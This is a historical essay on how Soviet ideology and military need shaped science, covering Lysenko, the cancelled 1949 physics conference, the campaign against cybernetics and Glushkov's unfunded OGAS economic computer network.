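Epigenetics is the study of changes in how genes work that do not alter the DNA sequence. Cells can turn a gene on or off by attaching small chemical tags to it, such as methyl groups. Hunger or stress can affect these tags, and in some organisms the changes last for several generations, so to that extent some acquired characteristics are inherited.

But the tags act on genes, whose existence Lysenko denied, and biologists discovered the tags with the methods of molecular biology. In 1974, two years before his death, Lysenko declared that his school had never used those methods and advised Soviet biologists to avoid them. Many researchers had proposed the inheritance of acquired characteristics before him, and some of his contemporaries supported it with much better experiments. His claim that he could turn one species into another was original, but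 nobody has reproduced the result. Graham concludes that none of Lysenko's original claims were right.

Vernalization is a good example because it does work through such tags. Cold changes the tags on genes that control flowering, and the changes last until the plant flowers. The plant resets the tags when it forms seed, so its offspring do not inherit the effect.

The campaign to rehabilitate Lysenko has made some Russian geneticists wary of epigenetics itself. Graham gives the example of the siege of Leningrad, in which between 670,000 and 1.2 million people starved. Researchers in the Netherlands and Sweden have studied whether much smaller famines affected the health of later generations, but Graham found no such study of the descendants of Leningrad's survivors. Vladislav Baranov, who lived through the siege as a child and became an expert on its health effects, told him, "No one wanted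 to work on this because it might affirm Lamarckism and Lysenkoism."

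## Bombs, rockets and computers: where military need limited doctrine, 1945–1954

While Lysenko's supporters were using the Western origin of genetics against it, the government was ordering other scientists to learn from the West as fast as they could. Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who headed Moscow's Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology, warned his staff in September 1950 that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind American computing and that they had five years to catch up. In December 1952 a leader of the institute's Party organisation also told the staff to weed "metaphysics and idealism" out of mathematics and physics.

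Gerovitch describes two competing slogans, "overtake and surpass" Western science and "criticize and destroy" it. Stalin told scientists in 1946 to surpass foreign science, and in March 1949 the Politburo instructed the editors of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* to criticise "modern bourgeois trends in science and technology". A scientist who borrowed a Western idea risked a charge of "kowtowing", and one who ignored it could seem to be holding Soviet science back. Officials tended to distrust a Soviet invention until the West had recognised it, but they also suspected that Western publications were meant to mislead them, reasoning that nobody would advertise a really good idea.

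Lysenko promised officials more grain from a home-grown theory, so in biology they could avoid a conflict between doctrine and practical need. They had no such option in physics, because no physicist offered to build an atomic bomb without quantum mechanics.

### The physics conference of 1949

Quantum mechanics was hard to reconcile with the official philosophy. The more exactly an experimenter fixes an electron's position, the less exact its momentum can be. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr concluded that some descriptions of nature exclude each other and that which one applies depends on the experiment, a principle he called complementarity. Soviet critics thought it made physical reality depend on the observer, a view Lenin had condemned as idealism.

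Early in 1948 Moisei Markov, who worked in Sergei Vavilov's physics institute, published an article giving complementarity a materialist interpretation. Vavilov had first sounded out the Party's propaganda officials, who seemed to approve. In April the philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov wrote in a literary newspaper that Bohr's philosophy was garbage. Pechenkin (2025) writes in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* that Maksimov did not want to throw out quantum mechanics and considered Einstein's theory of relativity the greater enemy.

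Physicists were also quarrelling over posts. Professors at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences physicists, who dominated the journals and resources. In 1944 the university's physicists passed over Igor Tamm for the chair of theoretical physics, which he had founded before the war. Two years later the academicians installed their own dean and professor, but neither lasted a year. After the VASKhNIL session of August 1948, the university physicists saw a chance to attack.

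In November 1948 the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, and Vavilov drafted a letter asking the Central Committee to allow a conference on idealism in physics and physics teaching. Vavilov added the Academy as a participant because Lysenko had won partly by settling the matter in an academy he controlled, and Vavilov did not want the university to do the same. The Party's Secretariat approved the plan on 31 January 1949 and scheduled the conference for 21–26 March.

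Aleksandr Topchiev, a deputy minister, chaired the organising committee, which met 41 times in three months. The university's side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. Its members searched physics books for idealism. After *Pravda* attacked "anti-patriotic" theatre critics on 28 January, they also accused colleagues of cosmopolitanism, and most of their main targets were Jewish.

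Kojevnikov, who read the committee's records, found that nobody accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. In its draft resolution, the committee condemned Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe for servility to the West, Petr Kapitsa for cosmopolitanism, and Markov and Yakov Frenkel for spreading the idealist side of physical theories. It also asked for more research money and graduate students for the universities. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics but would not have banned a theory. The records do not support popular accounts, such as Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, that describe a plan to reject relativity and quantum mechanics outright.

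By mid-March the organisers had reserved a hall, allotted 600 places and printed the invitations, but the conference did not open on 21 March as planned.

### Why it was dropped

Some physicists told a story that the bomb saved them. In one version, the police chief Lavrentii Beria suggested a purge of quantum mechanics and relativity, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, replied that the bomb depended on both. Beria told Stalin, and the conference was cancelled. This is hearsay. Kurchatov's deputy, I. Golovin, told it to the academician E. Kruglyakov, who put it in a book, and Kowalski translated the passage for a physics mailing list.

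Soon after the biology session, *Time* reported that the Soviet government had until then left its physicists alone because it needed them for a bomb, but that newspapers had now begun to attack them. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, makes the fullest case that physicists used the weapons programme as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and that this spared physics the fate of biology.

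Kojevnikov doubts that the bomb explains the cancellation. Kurchatov had not yet shown that he could build one, since the first test came only in August 1949. No one in Soviet politics could argue, even unofficially, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. The archives suggest a quiet manoeuvre instead. On 2 April Kaftanov asked for a new date, 10 May, but this time Vavilov did not sign the request. On 9 April the head of propaganda, Dmitrii Shepilov, advised the Secretariat to postpone the conference because the organisers had not prepared it properly. He proposed no new date, and the Secretariat agreed, apparently without much discussion.

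Vavilov was probably present. He was due to propose that the Academy elect Topchiev, the organising committee's chairman, as a full member, and Kojevnikov thinks the proposal may have been part of the intrigue. In October an official filed Kaftanov's plans with a note that the Secretariat had cancelled the meeting.

These papers show how Shepilov stopped the conference, but Pechenkin notes that no document gives his reason, so a warning from Kurchatov remains possible. The bomb project may also have restrained the attack before April. Kojevnikov reports that the university's side left people in the project alone, although the draft resolution named Landau, who was already doing calculations for it.

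Quantum chemistry is a useful comparison because it relied on the same physics but was much less important to the bomb. In 1951 Soviet chemists condemned the American Linus Pauling's theory of resonance, which describes some molecules as a blend of several structures, none of which exists on its own. Yet Pechenkin finds that the campaigns in chemistry, as in physics, led to no arrests and few changes of staff, and that Soviet chemists kept producing results that entered the world literature. A field could therefore escape the fate of genetics without being vital to the bomb. Neither physics nor chemistry had a figure like Lysenko, who had Stalin's personal support and an alternative theory that Stalin believed. The bomb probably made the physicists safer, but it was not their only protection.

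### What the state paid rocket engineers to do

Tsiolkovsky had developed his theory of rocket flight in the hope that people would settle space, but military needs determined when the largest sums of money arrived. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the Soviet government set up a special committee for atomic weapons. It added a second for ballistic missiles in May 1946 and a third for radar and missile defence in June 1947.

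All three had almost unlimited funds and could take people and materials from any part of the economy. Finance officials complained in vain that the agency running the atomic project did not send them its accounts. By the end of 1948 that agency employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers.

Military need, more than Tsiolkovsky's vision of space travel, seems to have guided Soviet spending on rockets. The government gave him a pension but started its crash programme to build large rockets 11 years after his death, when Germany had already used the V-2 to bomb London. Its engineers' tasks were also military. In September 1948 Moscow's new computing institute received three urgent assignments: a radio control system for long-range missiles, an electrical simulator of such a missile, and firing tables for anti-aircraft guns.

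Tsiolkovsky's books may have drawn some engineers to rocketry, which could help explain why they wanted to launch a satellite. They got their chance because the state wanted missiles. Sputnik, the first satellite, reached orbit in October 1957 on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

### The campaign against cybernetics

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines and animals both regulate themselves by feedback, in which the result of one action corrects the next. A thermostat, for example, turns off the heating once a room is warm. Wiener and his followers also compared the brain with a computer.

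In 1949 Soviet officials ordered journalists to produce more anti-American propaganda, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*. The next January, Time's cover showed the Harvard Mark III computer in military uniform and asked, "Can Man Build a Superman?" Boris Agapov, science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaia gazeta*, replied on 4 May 1950 with "Mark III, a Calculator", in which he mocked capitalists for dreaming of obedient robots to replace workers and soldiers, and described Wiener as old, fleshy and fond of cigars. In Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Gerovitch concludes that Agapov had not read Wiener's book and knew about cybernetics only from that issue of Time.

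Other writers took the article as a signal from above. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii borrowed most of his argument from it. He would have had trouble checking that argument against Wiener's book, because libraries had withdrawn the book after Agapov's attack. Wiener had criticised capitalism by warning that computers would devalue the human brain, as machines had devalued the human arm. Iaroshevskii took the warning for contempt, and claimed that "semanticists-cannibals" had concluded from it that most of humanity must be exterminated.

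In 1953 the leading Soviet philosophy journal published "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" under the name "Materialist". The article accused Wiener's followers of mechanism for applying the principles of computers to life and society, and said that this mechanism was turning into idealism. Other critics based the charge of idealism on Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy. In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" that would turn workers into extensions of machines and eventually replace them, in factories and in war.

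Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign, and suggests that he knew little or nothing about cybernetics. The dictionary entry appeared a year after Stalin's death, so the attacks did not depend on him by then. Journalists had a quota to fill and philosophers needed Western theories to criticise, which can explain the campaign without a specific order against cybernetics. Peters considers the campaign mostly anti-American, and quotes the information theorist Ilia Novik, who said that the critics showed "indifference and even fatigue".

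While the press attacked American computers, the government was secretly paying for Soviet ones. A decree of January 1950 started two rival projects to build large machines, the BESM at the Academy of Sciences and the Strela at the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction. In December 1951 a team of 12 designers and 15 technicians under Sergei Lebedev finished a smaller machine in Kiev, the MESM, which was the first Soviet computer to store its own instructions. Mathematicians soon travelled from Moscow to use it for weapons calculations. In 1954 the Strela won the competition, and seven Strelas went into military service.

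The critics had left room for this by calling the computer itself a "real scientific and technical achievement" and praising it for freeing people from tedious calculation. They condemned only the West's military uses of it.

### Storage instead of memory

Like other scientists under attack, computer specialists kept the "objective content" of Western work and let critics attack its philosophy. The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov explained the reasoning in magazine articles of 1951 and 1952, arguing that a theory's philosophical interpretation depends on the society that produced it but its content does not. Soviet mathematicians should develop Western formal logic, he wrote, even if Western logicians had idealist beliefs about the nature of mathematics. He added that Marxism could never conflict with the content of a science, because Marxism was itself scientific.

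Physicists and philosophers disagreed about where a theory's scientific content ended and its interpretation began. The Academy's physicists treated complementarity as part of the core theory, but militant philosophers claimed that it was only interpretation and therefore theirs to judge. In computing, the specialists themselves gave up the disputed part, Wiener's comparison of people with machines.

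They also replaced "memory" with "storage", "information" with "data", and "servomechanism" (a device that corrects its own motion by feedback) with "tracking device". In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid the term "logical operations" because logical reasoning belonged to philosophy. When Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, came out in Russian in 1953, its editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission".

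With these precautions, most Western works on computing appeared in Russian within two years. The editor of the Russian edition of one American handbook said in his preface that he had cut all "dubious analogies between people and machines". Wiener's own book was harder to edit in this way and did not appear in Russian until 1958.

In 1952 Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh wrote a secret report on Soviet computing that called comparisons between computers and the brain "totally absurd". They added that the Americans had 11 large computers in operation and 10 more under construction, while the Soviet Union was still building its first three. Since newspaper critics would never see the report, Lebedev and Keldysh either thought the comparison was absurd or believed that even officials in charge of weapons needed reassurance.

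### What the separation cost

Gerovitch finds that justifying the computer as a giant calculator protected Soviet computing but also narrowed it. Specialists used computers mainly for mathematical physics, such as solving the equations of explosions and missile flight. They could not easily propose to model living things, societies or economies, because critics of cybernetics had condemned such models. Meanwhile, American firms were turning the computer into a machine for processing business data.

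Some Soviet engineers wanted to use computers more widely. In 1954 Nikolai Matiukhin, who had led the construction of a small computer called the M-1, argued that a socialist country had even more reason than the United States to use computers for economic planning. In 1957 he joined a group designing a computer network for air defence, and he later designed military computers.

Scarcity, as well as doctrine, limited civilian use of computers. In 1955 the Academy opened a supposedly civilian computing centre, and a commission recommended reserving at least a fifth of its time for unclassified work, but military users largely ignored this. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked there, recalled that the nuclear scientists had the machine by day and the rocket designers by night, which left "maybe five minutes" for theoretical astronomy.

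Secrecy also kept people out of computing. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, based entirely on published sources. The censors held it for two years, and then the Ministry of Machine-Building allowed it to be published only as a classified book. Gerovitch suspects that the ministry sometimes used secrecy to hide technical details from the Academy, its rival in the race to build a large computer.

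The main philosophy journal began to defend cybernetics in August 1955, but the military still took most of the computer time. This suggests that scarcity and secrecy did more than doctrine to keep civilian users away from the machines. Doctrine probably had more effect on which projects specialists thought to propose, since even a biologist with a security clearance would have had trouble defending a computer model of the brain.

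### Did money matter more than freedom?

Soviet scientists built nuclear weapons, missiles and computers under one of the most repressive governments of the 20th century. Loren Graham has concluded, provocatively, that money mattered more than freedom to the success of Soviet science. In support, Peters suggests that Soviet science may have achieved more under Stalin, who funded it generously, than under Khrushchev, who allowed somewhat more intellectual freedom. Peters also notes that Nikolai Semyonov, Igor Tamm, Petr Kapitsa and Leonid Kantorovich did pioneering work under Stalin and later won Nobel Prizes.

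David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes closed defence laboratories as "islands of intellectual autonomy", where officials relaxed political controls and scientists exchanged ideas freely. If he is right, the best-funded scientists were also among the freest, so we cannot tell from their success whether funding or freedom mattered more. Peters thinks the pattern of funding explains the results better.

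Genetics is a stronger argument against Graham, because the general rise in research funds in 1946 did not save the geneticists' laboratories two years later. Kantorovich is also a doubtful example, because he won his prize for mathematical economics, which Nautilus lists among the disciplines suppressed under Stalin. According to Pechenkin, even in physics and chemistry, where the campaigns did little direct damage to research, they encouraged conformism and limited what scientists thought of studying, a loss that is harder to measure.

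Graham's claim is more convincing for catching up with the West than for surpassing it. Soviet bomb, rocket and computer engineers were mostly trying to reproduce what Americans or Germans had already built, and they could use Western publications and the work of spies. A former intelligence officer in New York says that between 1942 and 1946 he obtained more than 20,000 pages of classified documents on radar, computers and other electronics. Once somebody has shown that a machine can work, a rival can make rapid progress by spending heavily. Discovering something new depends more on scientists being free to choose their questions.

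### The American comparison

Gerovitch argues that the Cold War affected American and Soviet science in similar ways. In both countries the government became the main patron of the most promising fields, favoured those useful for defence, and imposed secrecy and loyalty checks. American scientists also adapted their language. Leaders of the National Science Foundation presented basic science as free of politics when they wanted independence and stressed its value for defence when they wanted money. Under pressure from anti-communists, many scientists stopped arguing publicly about civil liberty and negotiated privately with government agencies. Gerovitch compares this with Soviet specialists' retreat into technical work.

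He acknowledges that the means were very different. The American government withdrew security clearances and chose which projects to fund, while Soviet officials ran public campaigns across whole disciplines. Both states directed research towards defence, so the comparison works well for doctrine on goals. It works less well for doctrine on theory, because the American government had no official philosophy of nature by which to judge genetics or quantum mechanics.

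Soviet and American publishers both removed the other side's ideas from scientific books. A Soviet survey of mathematics published in 1956 included a chapter criticising Oswald Veblen and J. H. C. Whitehead for failing to define geometry in dialectical materialist terms. The American Mathematical Society later published an English translation without the sections on the ideological crisis of mathematics under capitalism.

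## Cybernetics as a science of communism and the network that was never funded, 1955–1982

In 1954 an official Soviet dictionary called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience. By 1961 the Communist Party was promoting it as a tool for building communism, and some supporters of cybernetics wanted a national network of computers to manage the economy. The Party never funded that network, although doctrine by then favoured it.

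### Feedback and the planned economy

Feedback, the central idea of cybernetics, suited a planned economy because planners also compare results with a target and adjust their next step. Suppose they want a factory to make 1,000 tractors a month, but it makes only 800 because it lacks steel. They see the shortfall and send enough steel for 200 more tractors, and the factory meets the target the next month.

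This works only if the reports are up to date. Suppose each report reaches the planners a month late, and they always adjust the steel supply by the full shortfall or surplus it shows. They will keep adding steel after the factory has caught up and keep cutting it after the surplus has gone. Monthly output then cycles through 800, 800, 1,000, 1,200, 1,200 and 1,000 without settling, even though the planners follow their rule perfectly.

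In the 1950s, people who saw the problem this way wanted computers to speed up reports and calculations, rather than a search for saboteurs.

Cybernetics appealed to people who wanted different things. According to Peters, scientists tired of political pressure liked its neutral mathematical language, while officials in Moscow saw a way to keep control of society without Stalin's violence. Party theorists already described "socialist democracy" as a kind of feedback between rulers and masses. *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (Gerovitch, 2002) describes Soviet cybernetics as a social movement whose members treated computer simulation as a universal method for solving problems and used it to challenge the existing order in science, economics and politics.

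### The defence of 1955

The rehabilitation of cybernetics began in 1952, when Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer, found a copy of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of SKB-245, a Moscow design bureau where he was studying military uses of computers. He concluded that the newspapers were wrong about it and showed it to his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. Lyapunov proposed that they write an article together and invite Sergei Sobolev to join them. Sobolev was a leading mathematician and a deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, so his name offered some political protection.

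The editors of the main Soviet philosophy journal, who were still printing attacks on cybernetics, agreed to publish the article if the Party allowed it. Peters thinks they may have expected a refusal or may have wanted a debate. Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but gradually, and suggested public lectures first. The two men lectured through 1953 and 1954, and the journal published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" in 1955.

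Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov presented cybernetics as a general theory, using the word "theory" six times in their definition. They quoted Wiener only once, choosing the remark that critics had used to accuse him of idealism, "Information is information, not matter and not energy." Wiener had added that no materialism could survive without accepting this, and they treated him as an ally of materialism. They also reversed the Cold War argument against cybernetics, suggesting that Western reactionaries might have deliberately given it a bad name to mislead Soviet scientists and slow them down.

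The same issue carried a second defence of cybernetics by an unlikely ally, Ernest Kolman, a philosopher who had defended Lysenko and persecuted mathematicians for their beliefs. In a 1954 lecture in Moscow, he had argued that the enemy would hardly found institutes and hold international congresses just to spread idealism, since there were cheaper ways to do that. He concluded that Soviet scientists should find out what the Americans saw in cybernetics. His article traced the field to respectable predecessors, including several Russian mathematicians.

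Critics and defenders of cybernetics both quoted dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, which had not changed between the condemnation and the defence. But Stalin had died, Nikita Khrushchev was calling for automated factories, and the armed forces had come to depend on computers. These changes explain the timing of the defence better than any discovery about what the philosophy implied.

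### What official favour brought

In 1959 supporters of cybernetics won a national Council on Cybernetics, headed by Axel Berg, an admiral and engineer. It began with eight sections, for mathematics, engineering, economics, computing machines, biology, linguistics, reliability theory and secret military work. By 1967 it had added sections for chemistry, psychology, transport and law, among others. In the later 1960s the Academy of Sciences counted cybernetics as one of the four main divisions of Soviet science.

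The council sheltered researchers whose fields had been in trouble. Structural linguists could work as cybernetic linguists, and physiologists who did not follow Pavlov as psychological cyberneticians. Gerovitch writes of a "common cause" between cybernetics and genetics, in which biologists described genes as "units of hereditary information". Physics institutes had given geneticists laboratories, and cybernetics now gave them an approved vocabulary for discussing heredity while Lysenko still had Khrushchev's support. The label came to cover so much that it became a joke. Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, a geneticist who corresponded with Lyapunov, once put a letter in the wrong envelope and called the mistake "a complete cybernetics".

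Official favour also brought funding for institutes. The Ukrainian Academy of Sciences founded a computing centre in Kiev in December 1957 with just over 100 staff, and renamed it the Institute of Cybernetics in 1962. Malinovsky (2010), a computer designer who worked there, reports in his history *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* that ten years after its founding it had 60 Doctors of Science and nearly 500 Candidates of Science, the lower Soviet research degree. The institute eventually employed more than 5,000 people. Its engineers designed the Dnepr, a sturdy transistor computer for controlling industrial processes, which Soviet factories produced from 1961 to 1971.

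The Party formally endorsed cybernetics at its congress of October 1961, which adopted a new Party Programme promising to lay the foundations of a communist society within twenty years. Khrushchev told the delegates that it was "imperative" to use cybernetics and computers more widely in production, research, planning, accounting and management. Berg and his colleagues had timed a volume of essays, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, to appear for the opening. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the volume proposed computer centres across the country to process economic information and suggest better ways to run the economy.

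Such wide support made the field harder to define. About 1,000 specialists, from mathematicians to physicians, met in Moscow in June 1962 and settled on a very broad definition, the "purposeful control of complex dynamic systems". Andrei Kolmogorov, a leading Soviet mathematician, thought the subject was information, and others preferred set theory or algebraic logic. In 1964 the information theorist Igor Poletaev complained that cybernetics was turning into an "all-encompassing science of sciences". Peters concludes that its institutions grew faster than its ideas could support. By the 1970s they shared little beyond the name and an interest in computer models, and in the 1980s the name "cybernetics" gave way to "informatics".

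### Kitov's shared network

Kitov wanted to apply cybernetics to the economy at once. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev, proposing that the state replace manual administration with computers and gradually connect them. In *A Internyet comunista*, Santos Junior (2024) thinks Khrushchev probably never read the letter, but Leonid Brezhnev, then one of his senior associates, welcomed it. A commission under Berg recommended producing computers faster and using them more widely in the economy. The leaders accepted this recommendation but ignored Kitov's idea of a network.

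That autumn Kitov sent Khrushchev a second proposal, to use computers that the state already owned. The armed forces had the best computer centres and needed only part of their capacity in peacetime. Kitov proposed a chain of centres, some underground, that would process economic data and switch to military tasks in a war. He began the proposal by sharply criticising the Ministry of Defence for adopting computers too slowly.

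A commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky heard Kitov before about two dozen listeners, mostly generals. The commission rejected the project on the grounds that military and civilian work must not mix. The Party then expelled him, and he lost his post as deputy head of the ministry's Computing Centre No. 1.

*The Unified State Network of Computing Centers*, a survey of Kitov's publications, quotes an interview in which he said senior officials were afraid computers would take their jobs. That may be true, but he had a personal stake in the matter. His first letter had also proposed connecting the country's computers, and nobody punished him for it. The second also attacked the military leadership and asked it to share its machines, which is the more likely reason for his expulsion. The punishment set back his career, but he later became chief designer of a computer management system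 for the Ministry of the Radio Industry, and the government adopted the system as a model for nine defence ministries.

### Glushkov's design

Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who directed the Kiev institute, knew what had happened to Kitov and employed him as his deputy in Moscow for defence work. In November 1962 the president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, took Glushkov to see Aleksei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister. Kosygin approved Glushkov's ideas and appointed him to chair a commission to prepare them for a government decision.

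The fullest account of what followed is a memoir that Glushkov dictated to his daughter in hospital in January 1982, when he was dying of a brain tumour. Malinovsky printed it. The memoir gives only one side of a long quarrel, so Glushkov's descriptions of his opponents' motives need some caution.

Glushkov first studied the system he wanted to improve. He spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration, worked through the planning process at Gosplan, the state planning agency, and visited at least 100 factories, mines and farms in 1963. Statistical offices were still using mechanical calculators designed in 1939. Vasilii Nemchinov, the statistician who had lost his directorship in the purge of 1948, had proposed large public computing centres where officials would bring problems and collect answers. Glushkov wanted machines that exchanged data directly, because his staff in Kiev had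 already processed measurements sent by a research ship in the Atlantic.

His system later became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System of Management. The early plan had these parts:

- About 100 large centres in the main industrial cities, with connecting lines fast enough to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto one in Moscow.
- About 20,000 smaller centres in large enterprises and ministries and in places that served groups of small enterprises.
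- A data bank that authorised users could consult from any point in the network after an automatic identity check.
- Mathematical models of the economy, which would use the regular flow of data.
- Electronic money.

Keldysh approved everything except the electronic money, which he thought would only cause controversy. Glushkov dropped it from the proposal and wrote to the Central Committee about it separately. Officials discussed the letter several times without reaching a decision. A payment system that recorded every transaction would have made bribery and illegal trade much harder to hide. Soviet managers often relied on such trade to get materials the plan had failed to deliver.

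The commission then cut the economic part, including the models, and left only the network. Officials treated the discarded section as top secret and had it burned, and the institute could not keep a copy.

Vadim Starovsky, who headed the Central Statistical Administration, opposed the project most strongly. He argued that his agency had been Lenin's idea and was doing its job well, so the state needed no new system. In November 1964 the government asked his agency to rework the plan. Its staff spent two years counting the documents passing through two remote offices, in the Arkhangelsk region and in Nukus in Central Asia. They calculated that each office would need a computer performing 2,000 operations a second, a fiftieth of the speed of a machine that Kitov's team had finished in the late 1950s. Glushkov thought the figure absurd. Another commission rejected the agency's version, and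 the government gave the task to Gosplan.

Gosplan took about two more years and produced no network either. Its officials drafted a decree under which every ministry would build its own computer system, on the theory that the systems would eventually merge into one.

### Twenty billion or a hundred billion

According to his memoir, Glushkov put the cost of OGAS at 20 billion rubles over three five-year plans, with 5 billion spent in the first. He expected the project to earn back that 5 billion within the same five years and to bring in at least 100 billion over all fifteen. By his figures, the state would have gained about 80 billion. Accounts of OGAS sometimes quote the 20 billion and 100 billion as rival estimates of its cost, but the memoir suggests that the 100 billion was the expected return.

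The cost estimate is easier to believe than the expected return. Nobody had ever run an economy this way, and Glushkov's example of success was a production control system that his team installed at a television factory in Lviv between 1965 and 1967. He also warned Kosygin that the programme would be more complicated than the nuclear and space programmes combined. Kosygin instead chose a reform proposed by economists and based partly on profit. Glushkov bitterly recalled that they had told Kosygin it would cost only the paper for the decree.

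### The Politburo session of 1970

At the end of the 1960s Soviet leaders learned that the United States was building computer networks, including ARPANET, which connected research computers in different cities from 1969 and later grew into the internet. The news revived interest in Glushkov's plan, and Andrei Kirilenko, a senior Party leader, set up a new commission. Glushkov begged him not to, because in his experience commissions ruined every project. The commission proposed a State Committee for the Improvement of Management, which would direct ten to fifteen existing institutes and build OGAS. Every member agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

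CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* dates the decisive session to 1 October 1970. Glushkov's memoir gives no date, but he remembered that Kosygin was away in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral, which took place that day. Brezhnev, now the Party leader, was in Azerbaijan. With the two men whose support mattered most absent, Mikhail Suslov, the Party's chief ideologist, chaired the session.

Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer played music when a hen laid an egg and turned the lights on and off. He said this had greatly improved production, and that the country should automate all its poultry farms before thinking about a national system. Glushkov laughed, Garbuzov told him off, and Suslov told Garbuzov that he was not in charge of the meeting.

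The Politburo then adopted a counterproposal that Glushkov had not expected. It reduced the new state committee to a department of an existing one, kept a network of computing centres, and dropped the economic models. Suslov admitted that the leaders might be making a mistake, but said such a revolutionary change was too difficult for the moment. Glushkov replied that the economy would be in such trouble by the late 1970s that they would have to reconsider. In November Kirilenko pressed Glushkov for an hour to take a senior post running the reduced version, but Glushkov refused.

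Two years later Glushkov heard that the finance minister, Garbuzov, had warned Prime Minister Kosygin that the Central Committee would use the new state committee to check on his economic decisions. If so, Garbuzov had killed the project by telling Kosygin that it would weaken him.

The state paid for hundreds of systems instead of one. The computer designers in Kiev developed a standard system for factories, first installed at a plant in Kuntsevo, and the government ordered 600 of these systems for nine defence ministries. But most of the ministries already had their own systems and didn't want to replace them, so only the Ministry of Machine Building standardised to any great extent.

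OGAS survived as a phrase in the documents of the 1971 Party congress, and Glushkov blocked an attempt to delete it before the next congress in 1976. *Pravda* published his article on the project, "For the Whole Country", in December 1981. A few weeks later an assistant to the defence minister visited him in intensive care and asked whether the minister could help. Glushkov answered, "Ask him for a tank!" He died on 30 January 1982.

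### Why the money never came

Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames the Soviet network's failure on unregulated competition between self-interested institutions. He argues that ARPANET succeeded because Americans combined well-managed state subsidies with cooperation between researchers, while Soviet agencies fought each other for resources. Many such fights are on record. Generals refused to share computers with civilians, the statistical agency defended its monopoly, and the finance minister turned the prime minister against a rival committee.

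Gerovitch considers the connection between information and power more important. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his observation that the cyberneticians wanted to reform the government with a tool whose uses the government defined. This better explains why officials kept the machines but removed the electronic money, the economic models and the new accounting, all of which would have let outsiders check what a ministry was doing. A minister with his own system could speed up his calculations and still decide what figures other people saw.

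The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different answers to whether a stronger patron could have saved the project. If rivalry was the only obstacle, a determined Politburo member might have imposed a settlement. Glushkov thought so, and complained that the heads of the nuclear and rocket programmes could take their problems to such a person but he could not. But those programmes did not threaten the ministries' control over their own figures, so their success does not show that a patron would have been enough for OGAS.

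Cost and poor equipment are the remaining possible explanations. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* blames the Ministry of Defence, which used a different specialised computer with its own programs for every type of weapon, so the machines could not work together. Soviet industry also made few computers suitable for handling economic records. The plan itself had weaknesses. Times Higher Education's review of Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the network as complex, multi-tiered and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the American design, in which messages travel in small packets that can take another route if a link breaks.

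These difficulties could well have made OGAS fail once construction had started, but they explain less about the decision not to start. The government went on buying computers for its ministries, and in 1970 it kept the hardware and cut the models, which were probably the cheaper part. Cost seems to have mattered more in the mid-1960s, when Kosygin compared 20 billion rubles with a reform that was almost free.

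A faster network would not have made reports more honest either. If the tractor factory in the earlier example made 800 tractors and reported 950, the planners would correct for a shortfall of 50 instead of 200, however quickly the figure reached them. Soviet managers had strong reasons to report that they had met their targets, as the collective farms did when they reported on vernalization. Glushkov expected the network to expose false figures by making them easy to compare, but every figure would still have come from someone who might be punished for a bad one.

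The history of OGAS shows how little official doctrine can achieve without a powerful institution behind it. A national planning network suited the Party, which had declared cybernetics a tool of communism and whose main economic belief was centralised planning. Gerovitch (2009) notes in *Ruling the World* that cybernetic visions of society entered official doctrine while the concrete projects failed in the hierarchy of power. The same doctrine also helped the network's opponents, since Starovsky could defend his agency by invoking Lenin.

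### The alarm in Washington

American officials took the Soviet promises more seriously than the Soviet finance minister did. In 1962 the Central Intelligence Agency reported on a Soviet plan for a "unified information network". John J. Ford, a Russia specialist at the agency, wrote several alarming reports on Soviet cybernetics, which caught the attention of Robert Kennedy, the attorney general. One evening in October 1962, Ford was discussing the danger with President Kennedy's senior advisers when news arrived that the Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba.

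Others shared his concern. An American reviewer of Berg's essay series wrote in 1963 that a country with a fully integrated economy run on cybernetic principles would be a serious threat to the West, and that the Soviet Union was ahead in that direction. He suggested that Khrushchev's threat to "bury" the capitalist countries might have referred partly to cybernetics.

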